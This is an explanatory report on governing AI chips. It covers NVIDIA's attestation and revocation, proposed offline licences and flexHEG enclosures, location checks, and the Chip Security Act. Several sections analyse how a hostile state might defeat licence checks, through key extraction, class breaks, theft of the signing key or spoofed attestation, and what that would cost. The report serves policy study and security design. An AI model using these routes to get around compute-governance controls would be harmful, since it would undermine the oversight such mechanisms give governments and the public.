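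## What could an authority revoke on an AI chip today?

NVIDIA can revoke the certificate of one of its data-centre chips, but the chip will keep computing. The company can also withhold services from the chip's owner. Licences that stop a chip from working when they expire are still only a proposal.

### What NVIDIA's chips already have

Since the H100, NVIDIA's data-centre chips have had the main parts that remote attestation needs:

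- a private identity key, different in every chip
- a chain of certificates leading from that key to NVIDIA's root
- reference measurements, which are signed files listing the values that genuine firmware should produce
- an online service that reports whether a certificate is still good

A verifier checks the chip's report much as it would a server processor's, and asks the status service about each certificate. If the service reports that a certificate is revoked, the verifier decides what to do.

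Attestation mainly serves customers who use NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. An owner who leaves that mode off and doesn't rely on any verifier loses nothing if NVIDIA revokes the certificates. A government that wanted a certificate revoked would have to persuade or order NVIDIA, the issuer, to do it.

### Three degrees of revocation

| Effect | What the owner loses | Does the chip still compute? | Status in December 2026 |
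|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers disbelieve the chip | Customers and data that depend on attestation | Yes | Exists |
| The maker withholds services | Partner status, and possibly updates, repairs or cloud access | Yes | Partly in use |
| A licence lapses | Use of the chip | No, unless the owner defeats the check | Proposed |

Cloud companies must now join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. NVIDIA's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and network delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA has not said when cloud companies outside the United States must start using it, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification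 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes.

Losing partner status could ruin a cloud company that needs NVIDIA's next generation of chips, but it would matter much less to a smuggler's customer, who was never a partner. Withholding repairs works slowly, on anyone who can't repair the chips themselves. If 5% of an owner's chips failed each year and nobody could fix them, about 77% would still be running after five years.

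### How an offline licence would work

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, a cryptographic mechanism that lets a chip operate only if it has a licence. The chip needs no network connection, since its owner can bring the licence on a memory stick.

James Petrie proposed in 2024 that a firmware update could add such a mechanism to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider this possible, with either the manufacturer or a regulator giving the authorisation. In outline, it would work like this:

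1. The manufacturer releases firmware that contains the licensing authority's public key. Secure boot prevents the owner from removing the check, and an anti-rollback counter prevents a return to firmware without it.
2. The owner sends the authority the chip's identifier and the number of the next licence it needs.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence containing the identifier, the licence number and an allowance of computing or time.
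4. The chip checks the signature, the identifier and the number.
5. It raises a counter in protected memory, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance.
6. It subtracts from the allowance as it works. At zero, it stops until it receives the next licence.

Suppose chip 58 has used 12 licences, and its owner presents the following:

| Licence | Result |
|---|---|
| Chip 58, number 13, 720 hours | Accepted, and the counter rises to 13 |
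| The same licence again | Rejected, because the chip has already used number 13 |
| Chip 59, number 14, 720 hours | Rejected, because it is for another chip |
| Chip 58, number 14, altered from 720 to 7,200 hours | Rejected, because the signature no longer matches |

The allowance can be a number of operations, a number of running hours or a calendar date. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days of constant work. If it were busy half the time, the same allowance would last 60 days. An owner could put a licensed chip in storage and use the allowance years later. A calendar date would prevent that, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back. Counting operations or running hours requires only a counter that the owner can't reset.

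The check is only as secure as the chip's existing protection. Petrie and Aarne warn that physical attacks can still defeat firmware with secure boot. O'Gara and colleagues say that licensing and similar mechanisms need robust protection against tampering, possibly by attackers with a state's resources, and list this as an open research problem.

### "Works until revoked" and "stops unless renewed"

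Disconnecting a chip can block a shutdown order but doesn't extend a licence. If chip 58 loads a 720-hour licence on 1 March and runs constantly, and its owner has no other licences in reserve, it stops on 31 March. If an authority issues a year's worth of licences in advance, refusing to issue more takes a year to have its full effect.

Renewal also puts honest owners at risk. With a million chips on 30-day licences, the authority has to approve about 33,000 renewals a day. Computers can easily sign that many, but a cyberattack, a legal dispute or an administrative failure could interrupt the service. Owners who renew after 20 days can keep their chips running through an interruption of up to ten days. If it lasts longer, chips begin to stop even though nobody has decided to revoke them.

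A longer licence better protects honest owners from such failures but also gives a hostile owner more computing after a refusal. Chips that run a hospital's systems might justify a longer term than chips in a large training cluster.

The authority could also attach conditions to renewal. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it might issue a new licence only after auditors receive evidence that the owner is following agreed rules. O'Gara and colleagues describe combining location checks with enforcement that stops chips from working in prohibited places. In either case, an owner with a stolen attestation key could falsify the evidence.

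### The key that signs the licences

Anyone who stole the licence-signing key could sign unlimited licences for every chip that accepts that key. This is a class break, even though each chip has its own identifier and no chip contains the signing key. In the cost model, an attacker would pay R once, and c would be the cost of computing a signature.

The thief couldn't use the key to shut chips down, because a licence only adds to an allowance. But if the authority lost the key, for example in a fire that destroyed the only copy, it could no longer renew any licence, and every chip would eventually stop.

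Splitting the signing power between institutions reduces both risks. Suppose five institutions each hold one share of the key, and any three can sign together. A thief would have to steal three shares, and the authority could lose two and still sign. If each share had an independent 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least three being stolen in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000. The real chance would be higher if all five institutions used the same software, since one flaw could expose every share. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar rule for their own system, where updates would need approval from a minimum number of preselected stakeholders.

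A split key doesn't help after a theft. The authority would have to replace the public key in the chips, and an owner with forged licences could refuse the update. Licence expiry wouldn't force the owner to accept it, because the forged licences would keep the chip running.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne describe a system, called flexHEG for short, that would do more than check licences. It has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors what the AI chip is doing and checks it against agreed rules, such as a limit on the computing used for one model. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The design would be open source so that outsiders could look for backdoors.

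To verify what an owner has done, the enclosure only needs to show marks of tampering that an inspector would find. Marks are not enough to restrict what an owner does in future, because the owner may not care about being caught. For that purpose, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can extract its keys or get around the rules.

Nobody could undo the damage from a false alarm in the second version, so Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare. They also want the guarantee processor to be able to block work without damaging the chip, so that destruction is needed only against physical attack.

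In the strongest version, all data going in or out of the chip passes through the guarantee processor, so it doesn't have to rely on the chip's own reports of its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the processor into the network controller, the part that connects the chip to other chips. A company other than the chipmaker might be able to do this.

They compare several ways of adding the system:

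- **Software and firmware** would be fastest, but would depend on the limited security of existing chips.
- **Retrofitted hardware** could go on existing chips, but an attacker might find it easier to separate from the chip.
- **Integrated hardware** would be the most secure and the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI development.

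Integrated hardware is estimated to take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total from the day a manufacturer starts work. Even a manufacturer that had started when the estimate appeared in April 2025 would not finish before the end of 2028. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, and only retrofitting, firmware and software could realistically meet that date.

### What location checks can establish

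Lawmakers have so far concentrated on finding smuggled chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wrote the October 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise cautions that such estimates are very uncertain, because researchers have to infer undetected smuggling from the cases that came to light.

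CSET compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of automatic geolocation. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, which times signals between a chip and trusted servers, met all four criteria.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up a suspicious result.

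Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET figure reported by Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Beijing, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, and it can't identify a building. Feldgoise says the checks help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. If a chip stopped responding to the checks, investigators would have a reason to look for it, but the chip would keep working in the meantime.

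### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Vietnam Star. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal background, but the quoted text is fairly clear. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

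The mechanism could be outside the chip. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count, and Commerce would choose which methods to require. Rehman objects that the word "periodic" allows predictable visits, which would give an owner time to move chips in or out.

If the act became law on 31 December 2026 with that text, its deadlines would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
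| Basic mechanism required | One year | End of 2027 |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | One year | End of 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | End of 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms required, if Commerce chooses | Two years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

The 2025 version allowed 180 days for each of the first two steps. The requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would apparently not cover chips already installed abroad unless they were exported or transferred again.

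These provisions call for evidence of diversion but do not require anyone to disable a chip. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the result is a report to the Commerce Department.

By early December, the act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it with two other chip bills. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report of his support. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

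Faisal says the act requires "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text allows inventory software alone, it will allow a method that CSET found was not secure enough.

### Sponsors, industry and NVIDIA

The bill's supporters said in May 2025 that the necessary technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

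Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he said they reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has an interest in showing the bill is workable, but NVIDIA's decision to make cloud companies use a tracking tool also suggests it considers some form of tracking feasible.

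NVIDIA has been much firmer about disabling chips. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them to get into the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It again said there was no kill switch when it announced its tracking software that December, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*.

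NVIDIA's security argument is strongest against a secret command that shuts chips down, since anyone who learned the command could use it. An expiring licence would be public and contain no such command. But an attacker could still stop honest owners' chips by keeping the licensing service offline long enough, and foreign customers might not want to buy chips that the US government could stop by withholding a signature.

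Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect.

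## Could revocation constrain chips held by a state that refuses to cooperate?

Revocation could stop a noncooperative state from using its chips only if the chips already needed licence renewals to keep working when the state got them, and the state couldn't easily defeat the licence check. No AI chip on sale works this way yet. Otherwise, revocation changes what outsiders believe about the chips, and any pressure on the state has to come from trade or diplomacy.

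A noncooperative state holds the chips and refuses the authority's inspections, updates and orders. It can disconnect the chips, refuse new firmware, defeat the restrictions chip by chip, look for a class break, or buy or build substitutes. How much it needs to do depends on the chips it has:

| The state's chips | Day 1 | After a licence period | After several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold without licensing | Work as before, but the state may lose support and new purchases | No change | Some have failed, and the rest lag behind newer chips |
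| Can attest but need no licence | Work as before, but verifiers reject them | No change | Outsiders know little about their current use |
| Need renewed licences | Work until their allowance runs out | Stop, unless the state has defeated the check | Depends on the cost of defeating them |
| Under an agreement with inspections | Other members know that the state has withdrawn | Stop only if they also need licences | The state may have defeated them or built its own |

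### Chips already sold without licensing

Chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 are an example of chips held by such a state. Tavenner cites a figure of over 450,000. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a similar median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on the number and size of sellers in China. It estimates that these chips account for roughly a third of China's total computing power.

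An authority can't add a licence requirement to chips the state already holds, because the state would have to install the firmware. CNAS suggested putting early licensing firmware on chips before exporting them to places with a high risk of smuggling, but this would help only with future shipments. Legal sales can also add to the stock of chips without this firmware. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China.

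Obsolescence limits these chips more than revocation does. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the chips will be too old for the most advanced AI development within about four years of the next generation's launch. They will be outdated only relative to newer chips, so a state that can't buy new ones will fall behind its rivals but can still run every model it runs today.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a census in which owners would register their existing chips, some of which might go back for retrofitting. Aarne and Petrie expect good coverage because a few large companies hold most of the chips, but they warn that a government could press companies to falsify their records.

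### Chips that only attest

A state can stop attesting whenever it likes. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that verification can't physically prevent anyone from breaking a rule or force them to be verified. Verification depends on an outside threat, such as an end to chip sales, and they add that the actors most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to give in to such threats.

Attestation does let the other side notice when chips stop reporting. If 20,000 chips in one country report every week and then all stop, the other side knows within days that something has happened, though not what the chips are doing.

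A state can also hide a smaller diversion among ordinary losses, which Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and honestly loses track of 0.5% of them a year, or 500. If the government secretly takes another 200, the total of 700 just looks like a bad year for losses. If it takes 10,000, nobody will believe they were lost. Better record-keeping lowers the number a state can plausibly claim to have lost.

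Attestation would also make some existing tricks harder. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Allen cites a report that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. Copied serial numbers wouldn't let those machines pass attestation, because signing a fresh challenge requires the original chips' keys. But a state that had extracted the keys from its diverted chips could still have other machines answer for them.

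### Chips that need renewed licences

If the authority refuses to renew, the chips keep working until their existing licences run out. With 30-day licences, evenly spread renewal dates and no spare licences, the average chip has 15 days left. A state that expects a refusal would stockpile licences beforehand if the authority let it.

Chips without a license then stop or slow down. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance proposes that an unlicensed chip fall back to 1% of its performance. Under that design, 450,000 unlicensed chips would have the combined computing power of 4,500 licensed ones.

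Disconnecting the chips doesn't help the state now, and neither does refusing updates. It has to defeat the check or replace the chips.

### What it would cost to defeat 450,000 chips

The cost model R + nc, with R for research and c for each of n chips, gives a rough idea of when this is worth doing. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- **Number of chips:** n is 450,000, and every chip needs a licence. The smuggled chips don't, so this asks what would have happened if they did.
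- **Research:** R is $1 billion. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a design by Petrie, uses a secret project of that size as its example of a well-funded attacker that isn't a state. A state could spend more.
- **Price:** An equivalent unrestricted chip costs $30,000, and the state can buy as many as it wants. Several cases listed by Epoch AI work out at about $25,000 to $38,000 per chip at manufacturers' prices.
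- **Salvage:** A locked chip is worth nothing to the state.

| Cost per chip, c | Total cost | Total per chip | Share of the chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.0 billion | $2,232 | 7% |
| $1,000 | $1.45 billion | $3,222 | 11% |
| $10,000 | $5.5 billion | $12,222 | 41% |
| $27,778 | $13.5 billion | $30,000 | 100% |
| $50,000 | $23.5 billion | $52,222 | 174% |

Defeating the whole stock is cheaper than replacing it if:

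c < price − R/n = $30,000 − $2,222 = $27,778

Above that, the state would do better to buy other chips. Once it has spent R, the threshold for each further chip rises to the full $30,000, because it can't get the research money back.

The threshold depends much more on the price of a chip than on the number of chips smuggled. Across Epoch AI's range for that number, the threshold moves only from about $25,300 to $29,100. Swarajya, an Indian magazine citing the Financial Times, gives a black-market price of about $545,000 to $552,000 for a server rack with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. That is at least $68,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack, and would raise the threshold to about $66,000. If nobody will sell to the state at any price, the limit is what the computing is worth to the state, which could be far more for a military project.

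The research cost per chip is high when the stock is small. If R is $1 billion, a state that wants to unlock only 10,000 chips spends $100,000 on research for each one. If the attack itself costs another $10,000 per chip, the state would need to unlock at least 50,000 chips before unlocking them became cheaper than buying.

A design that destroys the chip when someone tampers with it raises the cost further. If an attempt costs $10,000 and only one in four succeeds, each working chip costs $40,000, more than a new one.

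If c is close to zero after a class break, the state could spend up to $13.5 billion on research and still do no worse than by replacing the chips. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, it could reasonably spend up to $1.35 billion.

### Why licences might hold

If licences expire, the state has to unlock its chips before its allowance runs out. Unlocking a dozen in a laboratory would achieve little, because training a leading model takes thousands working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accepts that a state with specialised laboratories could alter the circuits of individual chips, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands.

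Unlocking the chips would also take time. If one workstation unlocks one chip a day, 100 workstations would need more than 12 years to unlock 450,000 chips, but only 100 days to unlock 10,000. The delay therefore protects much better against the use of a whole national stock than against the use of a single large cluster.

Petrie's off-switch design is meant to raise c by spreading the check across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of essential circuitry and stop it when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker working on the circuits directly would have to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip.

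When a chip fails, the state can't ask the manufacturer for a spare, so it has to take a replacement from its own stock and unlock that chip too.

Even a successful attack on the licence check could be visible from outside. If a state has stopped asking for licences and its data centres still draw as much electricity as before, it has probably defeated the check or installed other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using power draw and thermal imaging to confirm that a data centre is off, and the same measurements could show that one is running.

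### Why a state might break them

A state can keep the chips in its laboratories for years and ruin hundreds while it learns to extract their keys. Nothing obliges it to reveal its progress.

What the state learns from attacking one chip may also make every later attack easier. A team of specialists might need a year to break the first chip, while a technician might need only a few minutes to break the ten-thousandth. TEE.fail and the extraction of root secrets from AMD's Milan processors show how far c can fall, although neither attack defeated a licence check.

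The state could also look for a weakness that all the chips share. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats an openly hostile state as its "ambitious" threat model. Such a state may have people involved in designing or making the chips, and may know of unpublished flaws in the cryptography. Ten thousand security blocks do not protect against a flaw they all share, or against theft of the key that signs the licences. *Hardware-Level Governance* considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one backdoor could affect an entire production run.

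That paper also doubts that blocks as small as Petrie's leave enough room for defences against physical attack. Nobody has yet made or attacked a chip that contains either his off-switches or flexHEG.

The proposed spending on defence is at most a tenth of the R assumed above. Petrie and Aarne outline a flexHEG project, costing $10 million to $100 million, to develop an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. They suggest treating an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state as a separate project, and think governments with classified knowledge might be better placed to judge whether it is feasible.

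The argument from cost per chip holds only if there is no cheap, reusable way to bypass the licences. Nobody can show that in advance, and a state that found one would have good reason to keep it secret until it needed it. Licences are therefore more credible as a way to delay a state or raise its costs than as a permanent barrier.

### When a state withdraws from an agreement

While an agreement is in force, inspectors can examine a random sample of chips for tampering. If they check a fraction p of them and the state has tampered with n, the chance of finding at least one is:

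1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie plan tests of newly made devices around the chance that a random sample will include an altered chip. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips. The chance rises to over 99.9% for 10,000 chips, enough for a large cluster, but is only 0.1% for a single chip. Inspections are therefore likely to expose preparations for a forbidden training run but unlikely to stop the theft of a finished AI model, since Aarne and Petrie say that might require compromising only one device.

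When the state withdraws, it sends the inspectors home, so any later marks of tampering are useless because nobody is there to see them. The other members learn of the withdrawal at once, but whether the state can still use its chips depends on how the agreement works.

Under an agreement based on verification, the chips report their workloads but don't restrict them. A state that withdraws can use all of its chips on day 1, and so can every other state. Under an agreement based on a shared set of rules, the chips won't run forbidden workloads, and no member can change the rules alone. A state that withdraws has to bypass the restrictions on its chips or make new chips, which gives the others time to react.

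Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than agreements based on prevention. If chips enforced shared rules and one state secretly found a class break, that state would be the only one with unrestricted chips, and it might be able to block any change that would free the others. Under verification alone, the others could respond immediately, so the first state to leave would gain a smaller lead. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of unrestricted use could do catastrophic damage, which they didn't consider very plausible when they wrote in April 2025.

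They also modelled whether two rival powers would stay in an agreement at all. In their example, each side values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning, and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. They find that this could be enough to keep both sides in. The margin may be thin. If the present balance counts as 1, and both losing and catastrophe count as 0, racing is worth:

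0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01

In that simplified version, staying and leaving are almost equally good, and staying is better only if a catastrophe would be worse than losing. A government that doubted the danger, or was more confident of winning, would leave.

States that don't trust any monitoring could use a cruder option described in *The Closing Window* (2026), which is to switch their chips off or disconnect them while inspectors from rival states confirm it. This works with existing chips, but the owners lose all the income from running AI models on them. A state can also switch its chips back on as soon as it withdraws from the arrangement, although outsiders might notice the power draw.

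*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. It would make cheating easier to detect, but it wouldn't stop a state willing to leave the agreement openly.

### How much security the main proposals promise

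None of the main proposals claims that today's chips could withstand a noncooperative state. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial owners, and recommends working up to the hardest case. Early licensing firmware would be an extra precaution on exports. Chips that show signs of tampering would come next, for places that allow occasional inspections, followed by chips that resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

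RAND is more cautious about the hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance*, its 2024 report found that the security features of existing AI chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The RAND report called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chip, although it considered a licensing scheme similar to a product Intel already sold for unlocking processor features.

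Aarne and Petrie expect enforcement to work best when nearly all new AI chips have it, because a state could otherwise move its work to unrestricted chips. They would back up the enclosures, which may be imperfect, at least at first, with a chip registry, inspections and intelligence agencies.

*Hardware-Level Governance* argues for a lower standard of physical security. Breaking the restrictions should cost companies and criminal groups more than complying. If a state breaks them, inspectors should be able to find evidence later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks on nuclear material. This standard is realistic when a state wants to stay in an agreement and cheat in secret, but it does little against a state that has expelled the inspectors and doesn't care whether its violations are known.

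### Objections to remote disablement

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with US export rules. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own restrictions that July. Security may not have been the only reason, since China also wants its companies to use domestic chips.

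An expiring licence would openly let a foreign authority disable a state's chips, a power that China suspected NVIDIA of hiding in its products. *Hardware-Level Governance* predicts that many states will reject this however well the technology works. It notes that the IAEA operates with its members' consent and can't switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

The authority could also misuse its power, for example by refusing licences to win a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects owners well, but a noncooperative state in that group could license its own chips, and one outside it would need only one member willing to license them. If five states shared the power and a licence needed three signatures, one willing member would no longer be enough, but any three of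 the five could shut down another country's chips by refusing to sign.

Another safeguard would always let chips run in small clusters or run models that the authorities had already approved. Hospitals and universities could then keep using their chips during a dispute, but so could the noncooperative state, within the same limits.

Mistakes are another risk. An authority can correct a wrongly refused licence by issuing a new one, much as Nintendo lifted its mistaken bans, but a government whose data centres suddenly stopped might take the error for an attack. If false alarms in tamper-sensing enclosures destroyed 1% of 450,000 chips each year, owners would lose 4,500 chips worth $135 million. At a rate of one in 10,000, they would lose 45 chips a year.

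Buyers may prefer chips without such controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raises the question of whether controls like those in the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in American technology. That bill wouldn't disable any chips, so a licence requirement would strain buyers' trust much more.

China's plans may not depend much on whether revocation could constrain its chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that permission to buy the H200 did not appear to be changing China's effort to build its own AI hardware and software. McGuire argues that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can't catch up with NVIDIA. If both are right, licensing would do little to speed up China's existing effort, and China would still want American chips in the meantime. The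 greater commercial risk may be losing buyers in other countries, which now have no strong reason to avoid American chips.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI says US rules generally permit. Rented access is much easier to revoke than a chip in China, because the cloud company can close the account the same day. A state preparing for a break in relations would therefore prefer chips on its own territory.

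Licensing also depends on a few countries controlling the production of advanced chips, because a state that can make enough good chips of its own doesn't need to defeat the licensing on anyone else's. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. The countries that now dominate production lose their leverage by about 2032 in the paper's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in its optimistic one.
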